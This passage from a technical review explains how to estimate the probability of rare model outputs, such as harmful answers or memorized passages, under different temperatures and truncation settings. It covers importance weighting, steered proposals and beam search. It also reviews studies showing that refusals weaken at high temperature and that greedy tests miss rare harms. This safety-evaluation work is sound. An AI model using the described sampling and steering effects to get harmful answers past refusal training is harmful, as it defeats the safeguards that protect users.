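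A short list of token probabilities is much more useful for recomputing an output's probability at a lower temperature than at a higher one. Suppose the 20 listed tokens have a combined probability of 0.95 and the last of them has 0.002. At T = 0.5, the unlisted tokens add at most 0.05 × 0.002, or 0.0001, to the normalizer, which is usually negligible. At T = 2, they add at least 1.1, and with GPT-2's vocabulary they could add as much as 50 if thousands of them shared the remaining probability equally. We can't tell from the list where in this range the true value lies, so the estimated probability of a text at the higher temperature could be wrong by a factor of ten or more for every token.

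Outsiders can't use this procedure on some of the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from their requests whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off. Users of these two models can't choose the sampler or get the log-probabilities needed to convert a result, so they have to sample repeatedly and count how often the output appears. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but the resulting probabilities describe the model without reasoning, which may behave differently.

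### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning creates a difficulty that full access to log-probabilities wouldn't remove. Before its visible answer, a reasoning model writes a text of its own, which users may not see. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, confirms that the company's interface doesn't show these tokens, although they still take up space in the model's context. The probability of a visible answer y to a prompt x is a sum over every reasoning text r that could come before it:

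q(y | x) = Σ_r q(r | x) × q(y | x, r)

Teacher forcing gives the answer's probability after one reasoning text at a time. There are far too many reasoning texts to list, so the answer's total probability can't be calculated exactly. With an open model, one can draw reasoning texts from the target sampler, compute the answer's probability under that sampler after each one, and average the results. This average is an unbiased estimate of the total probability, and it can take far fewer draws than sampling until the answer appears.

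The average can still be far too low if the sample misses rare reasoning texts that make the answer likely. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5 after 1 percent of reasoning texts and one in a billion after the rest. Its true probability is about 0.005. A sample of 100 reasoning texts has a 37 percent chance of including none of that 1 percent, and the estimate would then be one in a billion.

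Changing the temperature or the cutoff also changes which reasoning texts the model is likely to write. Drawing those texts at T = 1 and rescoring only the answer at T = 0.7 estimates the answer's probability for a system that reasons at T = 1 and answers at T = 0.7, rather than one that uses T = 0.7 throughout.

### One text, several token sequences

A sequence probability is the probability of one particular sequence of tokens, but the same text can often come from several token sequences, since a model may write a word as one token or as several shorter ones. If every run of consecutive letters in a ten-letter word were a token in the vocabulary, the model could write that word in 512 ways. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that produce it.

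Software normally splits a given text into tokens in one standard way, and teacher forcing scores only that split. The result is a lower bound on the probability of the visible text, because other splits can produce the same text. The bound is probably close in most cases, since models learn from text split in the standard way and should rarely use other splits. But truncation can make the standard split impossible while leaving another one possible.

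Suppose the toy model's first-ranked token is "c", its third is "d", its fifth is "cd", and the other two start with different letters. The model can write "cd" as a single token, which is the standard split and has a probability of 0.01, or as "c" and then "d", which has a probability of 0.06. An output therefore begins with "cd" 7 percent of the time. With top-p at 0.9, the single token's probability falls to zero, so the kept-set test would rule the text out. But the probability of the two-token version rises to 0.066, so users would still see "cd" at the start of about one in 15 outputs.

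Hayes and colleagues count a match only when the tokens at the same positions agree. Their 16.2 percent is therefore the probability of one token sequence, and the same characters could be somewhat more likely to appear because other token sequences can spell them. A leaked password or phone number does the same damage however it is split into tokens, so it is better to also score the most plausible alternative splits and add up the probabilities.

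The same problem can arise when someone saves outputs as text and scores them later. Splitting the text into tokens again may produce different tokens from those the model drew, and so a different probability. If the software splits the prompt and output together, the boundary between them can also move, because the last characters of the prompt may merge with the first characters of the output. Saving the token IDs along with the text avoids both errors.

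## How can the probability of a whole class of outputs be recomputed?

A behaviour such as giving a harmful answer covers too many texts to list and rescore, so its probability under a new sampler has to be estimated from a sample of outputs. The sample can come from the new sampler, or from the base sampler if each output is weighted by its probability under the new sampler divided by its probability under the base sampler.

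### Importance weighting

Statisticians call this method importance weighting, and they call the distribution that supplies the samples the proposal. Let g(y | x) be the probability of output y under the proposal and q(y | x) its probability under the target sampler. The event probability under the target sampler is the sum of q(y | x) over every output in the event E. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(y | x) leaves the sum unchanged:

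q(E | x) = Σ g(y | x) × [q(y | x) / g(y | x)], summed over every y in E

The right-hand side is an average over outputs from the proposal. An output in E counts as the ratio in brackets, its importance weight w(y), and any other output counts as zero. With N outputs y_1 to y_N from the proposal, the estimate is therefore

(1/N) × Σ w(y_i), summed over the outputs that show the behaviour

Teacher forcing supplies both probabilities in the weight. If the base sampler is the proposal, the formulas from the earlier sections give the weight directly:

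- For a temperature T without truncation, w(y) = p(y | x)^(1/T − 1) / (S_1 × … × S_L).
- For truncation at temperature one, w(y) = 1 / (Z_1 × … × Z_L) if every token is in the kept set, and zero otherwise.

The harmful answer has only two wordings, V and U. Among 100,000 three-token outputs from the toy model's base sampler, about 360 will be V and 100 will be U. At T = 0.5, V has a weight of 0.044 and U has a weight of 0.012, so the answer's estimated probability is (360 × 0.044 + 100 × 0.012) / 100,000, or 0.00017. With top-p at 0.9, V has a weight of zero and U has a weight of 1.17, so the estimate is 0.00117. Both estimates use the same 100,000 outputs and match the exact values.

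Reweighting saves work when someone has already collected and judged a set of outputs. A harmful answer is harmful whichever sampler produced it, so the same judgments can be reused for many samplers, and only the weights change. The alternative, for anyone who can run the model, is to draw new outputs from the target sampler.

### A condition that works in one direction

The proposal must be able to produce every output that belongs to the event and that the target sampler can produce. This is Yang and colleagues' condition, and Angell and colleagues' is slightly stronger, requiring that the proposal can produce every output the target can, including those outside the event. The base sampler gives every token a nonzero probability, so it meets both conditions for any target.

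A truncated sampler may never produce some of the outputs in the class. Among 100,000 outputs that the toy model generates under top-p 0.9, U appears about 117 times and V never appears. Weighting each U by 0.95³, or 0.857, gives an estimate of 0.001 for the harmful answer's probability under the base sampler, but the true value is 0.0046. Drawing more outputs only brings the estimate closer to 0.001, and the outputs contain no sign that V, the more probable wording, is missing.

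Estimates from a truncated sampler's outputs average to the probability of the part of the event that the sampler can reach. This average is a lower bound on the probability of the whole event, and it can be zero. A single estimate may still exceed the whole event's probability by chance.

Truncated samples can still be used to estimate probabilities under heavier truncation of the same kind. Outputs from top-k with k = 40 can be used to estimate probabilities at k = 20, and outputs from top-p at 0.95 can be used for 0.9, because the larger set of kept tokens always contains the smaller one. This isn't guaranteed between top-k and top-p. After the word "The", which many different tokens can follow, top-p may keep thousands of tokens that top-k discards.

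The condition can also fail when the model changes but the settings don't. If a new version of the toy model swapped the probabilities of the third- and fourth-ranked tokens, top-p at 0.9 would keep a different third token. Old outputs would never contain that token, so they couldn't be used to estimate how often the new version produces a text that includes it. Saving the old kept sets and applying them to the new version would make the weights valid again, but the estimate would then be for a sampler that nobody uses.

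The condition is easy to break by accident. llama.cpp applies top-k, top-p and min-p by default, so a person who sets only the temperature to one still samples from a truncated distribution. Outputs intended for later reweighting should be sampled with all truncation switched off.

### How much the samples are still worth

Reweighted samples are usually worth fewer direct draws than their number suggests, because a few large weights can dominate the average. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

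(w_1 + … + w_N)² / (w_1² + … + w_N²)

If all the weights are equal, this is N. As a share of N, it approaches one divided by the average squared weight as the number of samples grows. Yang and colleagues note that this limit equals exp(−D_2), where D_2 is the Rényi divergence of order two between target and proposal, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D_2 = log Σ q(y | x)² / g(y | x), summed over every y

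In the toy model, each generated token adds the same amount to D_2, so the share shrinks by a constant factor per token. At a target temperature of T = 0.5, the sum of q_i² / p_i over the five possible tokens is 1.234, so each generated token multiplies the share by 1 / 1.234, or about 0.81. The table shows the share that remains when the outputs come from the base sampler.

| Target sampler | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
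|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.9 | 93% | 70% | 49% |
| T = 0.8 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| T = 0.7 | 49% | 2.9% | 0.08% |
| T = 0.5 | 12% | 0.003% | less than a billionth |
| Top-p 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 60% | 7.7% | 0.6% |

At T = 0.5, a typical hundred-token text contains 83 first-ranked tokens. A typical text from the base sampler contains 60, and fewer than one in a million base texts contain 83 or more, so the target sampler's typical outputs are almost absent from the sample. A typical base output has a weight of about 2 × 10^−10, although the average over all possible base outputs is exactly one. Real models are often more certain of the next token than the toy model. In those cases the typical weight shrinks less per token, but the shrinkage still compounds with length.

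Reweighting samples to a higher temperature is harder still. At T = 2, the toy model's effective sample size falls to 3.5 percent of the samples drawn after ten tokens. With a real vocabulary the loss can be much greater, because heating makes thousands of rare tokens more probable and the base sampler hardly ever draws them. In the earlier extreme case, where GPT-2's top token has a probability of 0.9 and all others share the rest equally, the effective sample size falls to 10 percent after one token and to about one part in eight billion after ten.

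For top-p, the share that remains after n tokens is at least p^n, because no weight can exceed p^−n. At the threshold of 0.999 that Anthropic sometimes uses for Claude, at least 61 percent remains after 500 tokens, so reweighting base samples is still efficient. At 0.99, the other typical threshold, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.7 percent.

These shares describe the sample as a whole, and the estimate for a particular event can be much more or less precise than they suggest. The harmful answer made up of V and U is 27 times as common under the base sampler as at T = 0.5. Reweighting 100,000 base outputs estimates its probability at T = 0.5 with a typical error of 5 percent. The same number of direct draws at T = 0.5 would contain it about 17 times and give a typical error of 24 percent. Matching the precision of the reweighted estimate would take 2.4 million direct draws.

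W, by contrast, appears about 85 times in a million direct draws at T = 0.5, but has less than a one in a million chance of appearing even once in 100,000 base outputs.

The effective sample size can be high even when the estimate is badly wrong. In the earlier example, an output is harmful if it begins with V or is W. At T = 0.25 the true probability of a harmful output is 0.22, nearly all from W. A set of 100,000 fifty-token base outputs would contain about 360 that begin with V and almost certainly no W, so the reweighted estimate would be about 7 in 100 million. If each weight covers only the three tokens of V, all the harmful outputs in the set have the same weight, so the effective sample size among them is about 360, the maximum. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that when parts of an event never turn up in the sample, the true error can be arbitrarily large while the observed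 effective sample size stays high.

The weight can stop at the third token because the first three tokens already determine that the output is harmful. The ratios for all later tokens average to one, so including them would only add noise. Stopping early can make the estimate usable for long outputs. If an answer is harmful whenever it opens with the fifth-ranked token, the weight at T = 0.5 is 0.023 regardless of the answer's length, and the estimate is 0.01 × 0.023 = 0.00023. Stopping early doesn't work when the judge needs the whole answer to decide whether it is harmful.

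### Why discarding outputs is not enough

For a truncated target, counting how often the behaviour appears among the base outputs that pass the kept-set test is unreliable. The count leaves out the retained masses, so the error can be large.

A model might start with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and then write fifty more tokens. At each of those steps, top-p at 0.9 keeps 92 percent of the probability after A and 99 percent after B. The target sampler keeps both A and B at the first step, so half of its outputs start with A. But under the base sampler, only 1.5 percent of the outputs that start with A pass the test, compared with 61 percent of those that start with B, so 2.5 percent of the outputs that pass start with A.

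Dividing by the retained masses corrects this. A surviving output that starts with A has a weight of 65 and one that starts with B has a weight of 1.65, so the weighted share of A returns to one half. Without the weights, the estimated probability of a harmful behaviour that follows A would be too low by a factor of 20.

### Drawing from a less safe version of the model

If the base sampler almost never produces a behaviour, reweighting its outputs can't help, because the sample will usually contain no examples of that behaviour. The remedy is to sample from a proposal distribution that produces the behaviour more often. The ideal proposal would produce only outputs that show the behaviour, in the same proportions as the target. Every output would then have a weight equal to the event probability, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing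 that probability, so practical methods approximate it.

Angell and colleagues sample answers from a steered copy of the model under test, shifting its internal activations as it generates text to make harmful answers more common. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the steered model further from the original, so the weights vary more. Two adjustments limit this:

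- **Mixing.** Each next-token distribution is a blend, with a share α from the original model. This guarantees the support condition, and no token can then contribute a ratio above 1/α.
- **Switching.** The steered model writes only the opening tokens and the original model writes the rest. Every later token has a ratio of exactly one.

With α = 0.5 and a switch after five tokens, no weight can exceed 32, however long the answer is. An automatic search over a tenth of the test requests sets the steering strength, the blend and the switching point.

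The toy model shows how the estimate depends on the target sampler. Suppose steering raises the fifth-ranked token's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 for the first token only, and the target sampler generates the rest. If the target is the base sampler, 1,000 draws contain V about 36 times, each with a weight of 0.01 / 0.10, and the estimate is 0.0036. If the target is T = 0.5, the first token's probability in the numerator becomes 0.00023. V then appears about 69 times in 1,000 draws, each with a weight of 0.0023, and the estimate is 0.00016. Direct sampling at T = 0.5 would take about 6,300 draws on average to produce V once. If the target is top-p at 0.9, the numerator is zero, so the estimate is also zero.

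The numerator of each weight must contain the original model's probabilities after the target's temperature and truncation. The denominator must contain the probabilities that actually produced the draws, including any temperature applied to the steered model. To estimate a rate at T = 0.7, it makes sense to run the steered model at 0.7 as well. Otherwise the weights have to correct for the temperature change as well as the steering, and over a long answer that alone can leave a few draws with most of the weight. For a truncated target, one can also restrict the steered model at each step to the tokens the original model's truncation keeps, so that every draw is a text the target can produce.

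Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They compared estimates from 1,000 steered draws per request with the frequency of harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary draws at temperature one. Across their experiments, the steered estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flatter the user or invent facts in reply to harmless questions. The gain was larger for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

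Ordinary sampling used 10,000 draws, so it could check these results only down to a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which none of those draws contained a harmful answer. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5 × 10^−12, which is too small to confirm with any feasible number of ordinary draws. An estimate like this will usually be too low if the steered model seldom uses the harmful wordings that the original model is most likely to use.

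The judge's errors also limit the method. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a true rate of one in a million is impossible to measure, however good the weights are. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

Angell and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, but they propose judging only the final answer for these models and computing the weight over the reasoning and the answer together. The reasoning may run to thousands of tokens, and the ratios could vary so much that few draws would contribute much to the estimate, unless the steered model writes only a small part of those tokens.

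### Training the proposal

Steering needs examples of the behaviour, which are hard to collect if the behaviour is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training a copy of the model to be the proposal. They split the error of an importance-weighted estimate into two parts:

relative variance = (1/N) × [(1 − r) / r + D / r]

Here r is the event's probability under the proposal. D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the proposal distorts the proportions among the event's wordings and is zero if the proportions are right. In the toy example of V and U, with base samples and a target of T = 0.5, r is 0.0046 and D is 0.12. The first term is 216 and the second is 27, so most of the error comes from the event being rare in the samples.

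Training has to raise r without raising D too much. The training signal is a score that increases as outputs get closer to showing the behaviour, such as the average log-probability of a word the output must contain, so it can guide training even before any output shows the behaviour. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model at every token, and its strength increases when the effective sample size falls below a set level. The behaviour stayed rare when the penalty was too strong, but when it was too weak, the copy produced mostly the same few wordings and the estimates came out far too low.

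The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 and Gemma 2, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in the output, for which there is a precise reference value even at one in a billion. For GPT-2 outputs of fifty tokens and events with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 draws to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95 percent of runs, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. With 128 draws, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of 15 across events with probabilities down to one in a billion.

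Each event needs its own proposal, and each proposal took 38,400 outputs to train. Including this training, the gain for these fifty-token events was about 950-fold. For a more common event, three given words appearing in order (probability 0.0026), the method used 12 times fewer draws but 59 times more computation in total. Among the word-order events, the method began to save computation overall when the probability fell to about 3 in 100,000.

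Events with several parts were harder to estimate. When three words could appear in any order, the best saving was 11-fold after accounting for training, compared with 35-fold for a fixed order, because the proposal had to cover every ordering. Gemma 2 also needed about four times as many draws as GPT-2 for ten-token outputs. A harmful answer from a large model involves both a more complex event and a larger model, and there is no obvious score to train on, so the gains on single tokens are weak evidence of how well the method would work there.

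Yang and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring such methods, the mean squared relative error, is misleading. An estimate of zero adds an error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high adds 81, even though an estimate that is too low is more dangerous when judging safety. For a token with a probability of about 10^−10, the estimates were the worst in the comparison, scattered and mostly too low, yet this score showed the largest improvement over ordinary sampling. They instead measure error in orders of magnitude, so that an estimate ten times too low counts the same as one ten times too high.

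They also tested a method by Dorman and colleagues, which explores outputs by repeatedly making small changes. They gave it somewhat more computation than one of their own 128-draw estimates used, including training. The method accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events but produced no hits for events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

Estimating a rate for another sampler again means putting the target sampler's probability in the numerator. Outputs from a proposal trained for temperature one remain usable, but each weight gains an extra factor q(y | x) / p(y | x), which adds the variation described in the table above. Training against the target sampler from the start is better. If the target is truncated, the penalty becomes infinite as soon as the copy gives any probability to a token that the target has removed, so during training the copy must be restricted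 to the tokens that the target keeps at each step.

### Searching for the most probable texts

In some classes of output, a few texts account for most of the probability. Near-copies of a memorized passage are the clearest example. For these, Cooper and colleagues replace random sampling with a form of beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and repeatedly drops the least probable ones.

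The search holds 20 partial texts. At each step it extends every one of them with each of the 40 tokens that top-k would keep, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. The target sampler enters at this point, because each new token adds

log p(token | text so far) − log Z

to the running score, where Z is the retained mass at that step. After the last token, the search returns all 800 candidates with their exact probabilities under top-k. Adding up those that differ from the original passage by at most five edits gives a lower bound on the probability of a near-copy. Unlike a bound from random samples, this one is certain, because the candidates are all different token sequences and the search may miss some near-copies but can't count one twice.

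For a fifty-token prompt and a fifty-token continuation, the search processes 1,030 tokens, as many as drawing 20 random samples. If near-copies have a total probability of 0.001, 20 samples have a 2 percent chance of containing at least one. Estimating that probability to within 10 percent takes about 100,000 samples, or 4.9 million tokens.

For the *Great Gatsby* passage discussed earlier, the full search with Llama 1 13B raised the lower bound on the probability of a near-copy from 0.358 to 0.716. For another passage from the book, the bound for Llama 2 7B was about 0.01, which is 89 percent of the estimate from 10,000 random samples.

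The search works well here because a probable text can contain few unlikely tokens. In a fifty-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is at least 0.87, and at most nine tokens can differ from the model's most probable token at that step. Such a text tends to stay among the best 20 candidates throughout the search. Cooper and colleagues prove that a text will stay among them if its running probability remains above 1/21, or about 5 percent, at every step. Texts that fall below this threshold often stay among them too, but this isn't guaranteed.

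When Cooper and colleagues ran the search with Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* were below the extraction threshold of 0.001 when only the exact wording counted, but passed it when near-copies were included. For 1,289 of these passages, top-k gave the exact wording a probability of zero. The near-copies of each passage had a total probability of 0.086 on average, so about one attempt in 12 would produce one. Many of the differences were as small as a space next to a dash.

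The method also works for other samplers. A temperature T requires dividing the logits by T before computing the scores, and top-p requires replacing the 40 tokens with the set that top-p keeps. The search doesn't always have to be repeated, because teacher forcing can rescore the 800 texts under a different sampler. The new sum is still a valid lower bound because it adds exact probabilities of different members of the class, but it may be weak, since the new sampler might give more probability to near-copies that the original search dropped.

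A correct lower bound can be too low to be useful. In the toy model, a search that keeps two partial texts at a time never finds U, because it drops the third-ranked token at the first step. Its lower bound for U under top-p 0.9 is zero, although U's probability is 0.00117. The bound would also be far too low for a harmful answer that can be worded in countless ways. If a total probability of 0.001 were spread evenly over a million wordings, finding 800 of them would give a lower bound of less than one in a million. Counting every text the search didn't return as a possible near-copy gives an upper bound, but it is usually too loose to rule anything out.

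## What has been measured when the same prompts are run under different samplers?

Few experiments run the same prompts under two samplers and count the same outcome under both. Several compare one greedy answer per prompt with a large number of sampled answers, so both the sampler and the number of tries differ.

### One greedy answer against 10,000 draws

Angell and colleagues tested their estimator on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark. The requests contain no added text designed to get around a model's refusal training. For each request, they generated 10,000 answers by ordinary sampling and one by greedy decoding. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

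| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 draws at temperature one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy column has one answer per request, so its figure is also a per-draw rate, the share of all answers that are harmful. The figure in the other column grows with the number of draws under any sampler that can produce a harmful answer. Even a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63 percent chance of being counted there.

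The figures for Llama-3.1-8B could fit even a sampler that produces harmful answers less often than greedy decoding. Suppose the five requests with a harmful greedy answer produce harmful answers in half of their draws at temperature one, another 227 requests do so in one of every 2,000 draws, and the rest never do. About 74 percent of the requests would then have at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws, but only 0.8 percent of all draws would be harmful, half the greedy rate. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that sampled answers were no more often harmful than greedy ones when each request got a single try, and that the rate rose with the number of tries.

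Using the same number of draws for both samplers helps, but it can still hide a large difference in probability. Cooling the toy model to T = 0.5 makes V 23 times rarer, but the chance of seeing V at least once in 10,000 draws falls only from almost 100 percent to 79 percent.

A per-draw comparison would measure the fraction of draws that produce harmful answers under each sampler, with the same prompts, judge and truncation. The 10,000 draws already give this fraction at temperature one. Estimating it at another temperature would require new draws or reweighting the existing ones.

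The number of draws per request also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 draws per request, and to more requests beyond that. Neither ranking shows which model has the higher rate of harmful answers per draw.

### What greedy tests miss

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests that use one deterministic answer per prompt systematically underestimate rare, dangerous behaviour. They report that such behaviour appears only when testers draw many samples and vary the prompts.

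Part of this is true by definition, since a greedy test of the toy model would never show V or U, however long it ran. But when an experiment adds sampling, extra tries and reworded prompts all at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewrites of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and a greedy test over many rewrites would find some of those harmful answers without any sampling.

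Greedy tests can also overstate a risk. Under greedy decoding, the toy model always produces W, a run of fifty first-ranked tokens, but at temperature one it almost never does. Memorized text is a real example. With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3 percent of a set of training passages. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* reports that with top-k at 40, a user needs more than 17 attempts per passage before 1.3 percent of the passages have an even chance of appearing. Whether a greedy test understates the risk therefore depends on how many times users try.

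Joshi and colleagues distinguish a system that returns identical text for identical prompts from one whose outputs keep the same frequencies from run to run. Estimating a rare output's probability requires only stable frequencies. Even greedy decoding doesn't reliably return identical text, and Joshi and colleagues cite work in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

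### Failure rates at several temperatures

Some studies measure the rate of one behaviour at several temperatures, but they usually study common behaviours and define failure broadly. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, proposes sampling identical prompts many times to estimate the probability that a single answer fails. Broadwater calibrated the method on Gemma-3N-E4B, a small Google model, at temperatures from 0 to 1, then compared several models at 0, 0.5 and 0.8 on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories.

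*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a calibration phase in which the same prompts were run at several temperatures. About 5.5 percent of answers failed at temperature zero, and the failure rate rose with each increase in temperature. Harmful answers occurred at every temperature tested.

This like-for-like comparison measures failures rather than harm. Under Broadwater's definition, a failure is any answer, including gibberish, that the judge doesn't label safe and coherent. Since higher temperatures produce more gibberish, the failure rate could rise while the rate of usable harmful answers stayed level or fell. The mix of failure types did change with temperature.

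In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five runs at each. The study separates refusals from partial and full compliance. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, where the models fully complied in 3.0 percent of answers. Larsen suggests that the models may have become less coherent at that temperature rather than safer.

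The same answers became much less consistent at the higher temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose five answers did not all get the same label rose from 5.1 percent at temperature zero to 23.6 percent at temperature one. Across the four models, this share ranged from 4.9 to 12.0 percent at temperature zero and from 12.6 to 23.6 percent at temperature one.

These two trends are compatible. If a model complies with a prompt every time at temperature zero and three times in five at temperature one, its compliance falls and its inconsistency rises. The share of inconsistent prompts is another measure that depends on the number of tries, so it can't be used as a harm rate. Compliance is a per-draw rate, so Larsen's compliance figures can be compared across temperatures. But five answers per prompt at each temperature are too few to tell whether a prompt's compliance rate is 1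 percent or 1 in 10,000.

The judge adds noise to the labels. With all temperatures pooled, 32 percent of prompts to Llama 3.1 8B got inconsistent labels when another Llama model was the judge, and 27.3 percent did when Claude 3.5 Haiku was. At temperature zero, some of the inconsistency came from the judge and some probably came from small numerical differences between runs.

The effect of temperature also varies between models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared average harmfulness scores at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Llama-based models always had higher scores at 0.7, while temperature had no discernible effect on the scores of Mistral-based models.

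### Refusals at high temperature

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, give the most detailed figures on refusals. They ran seven open models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse, and drew ten answers per prompt at each of three temperatures. For the prompts a model refused under greedy decoding, they counted how often at least one of the ten answers was a coherent non-refusal.

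| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Each entry uses ten tries, so the columns are comparable, and refusals weakened as temperature rose in every model. The per-draw figures are consistent with this. On WildJailbreak, the largest of the three prompt sets, Qwen3.8-27B repeated its greedy refusals in 94.5 percent of draws at T = 1 and 84.0 percent at T = 2. The average at T = 2 across models and prompt sets was 91.9 percent. These figures count gibberish as a lost refusal, so not all of the other draws complied.

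Much of the change happens in the first few words. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts, 87 began with the same apology. At T = 2, 43 percent of the samples on refused prompts diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of these did not begin like any known refusal. The uniform opening makes refusals very stable under greedy decoding, but a sampler can depart from it by drawing a single different token.

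Every run combined temperature with truncation. Six models kept their default truncation settings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the default settings produced gibberish in 99.97 percent of answers at T = 2, so Howard and colleagues replaced them with p-less sampling. With top-p or p-less, raising the temperature can enlarge the set of kept tokens as well as flatten the probabilities within it. The results therefore describe these combined samplers, not a temperature of 2 alone, and the differences between models partly reflect their different truncation.

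Selecting prompts because the greedy response was a refusal also biases the comparison with greedy decoding. The greedy refusal rate on those prompts is 100 percent by construction, so sampling can only lower it. The selection leaves out prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding but refuses under sampling. On WildJailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of repeated refusals fell by 6.4 points between T = 1 and T = 2, but the share of all its responses that matched the behaviour the prompt set called for fell by only 1.3 points.

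Howard and colleagues looked separately at prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At T = 2, between 0.72 and 1.40 percent of the samples were harmful, depending on the model, and they conclude that the risk is low. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but one harmful answer in every 70 to 140 samples is still far more frequent than the one-in-a-million events that concern developers of heavily used systems. They give no matching figure for T = 1, and the greedy rate is again zero because of how the prompts were chosen, so we can't tell how much of this harm the higher temperature caused. The answers were also at most 128 tokens long, which leaves out anything harmful that would have come later.

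Their remedy, refusal-gated decoding, starts each answer greedily and checks the opening against a list of known refusals. If the greedy answer keeps matching, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise the system discards the attempt and samples from the prompt as usual. At T = 2, this raised the average rate of repeated refusals from 91.9 to 98.3 percent and lowered the share of refused prompts that got at least one non-refusal in ten answers to between 1.5 and 11.9 percent. The method does not change the probabilities for any prompt it passes to the ordinary sampler, including harmful requests that the model answers under greedy decoding.

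### Sensitivity belongs to the model

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* tested thirteen models with almost everything except the sampler settings held fixed, though it measured accuracy rather than a rare behaviour. Each model answered the same 50 questions from each of two exams three times at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, without truncation. Six fragile models lost far more accuracy on MMLU-Pro between the lowest and highest temperatures than the other seven did.

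In the fragile models, the share of outputs that hit the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the models did not choose wrong answers more often. Another model labelled a sample of these outputs. It classed every Llama-3.1-8B output that hit the limit at temperature 1.3 as degenerate text, and those at 0.7 as coherent but cut off. This supports Larsen's suspicion that, in harm measurements, a low compliance rate at high temperature may only mean that the model has stopped making sense. Llama-3.1-8B had lost 8 points by temperature 1, where Angell and colleagues sampled it.

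Llama-3.2-3B lost 37 points on MMLU-Pro in llama.cpp and 36 in Transformers with more precise weights, so the drop wasn't specific to one program. Later training made a large difference. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B start from the same base model, but Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 38. A conversion factor between two temperatures measured on one model therefore may not hold for another, even one built on the same base.

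Truncation recovered most of the lost accuracy. On the fragile models tested, the best truncation method at temperature 1.3 brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. In the seven models of the main experiment, reversing the order of temperature and truncation changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. The order can still determine whether a rare output such as U is possible at all, but an accuracy test would not detect this.

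All thirteen models had 12 billion parameters or fewer and ran with reasoning switched off. The 50 MMLU-Pro questions all came from the business category, but Llama-3.1-8B again had a much larger loss than two other models on a second set drawn from all 14 categories.

### Memorized passages under different samplers

The cleanest comparison across samplers comes from memorization, where researchers can calculate each text's probability instead of waiting for it to appear in samples. Hayes and colleagues took 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are in Pythia's training data, and computed the probability that Pythia 2.8B would continue each one exactly. They varied k, the top-p threshold and the temperature one at a time. They kept the same passages, number of attempts n and required chance P of seeing the text at least once, so the extraction rates are directly comparable.

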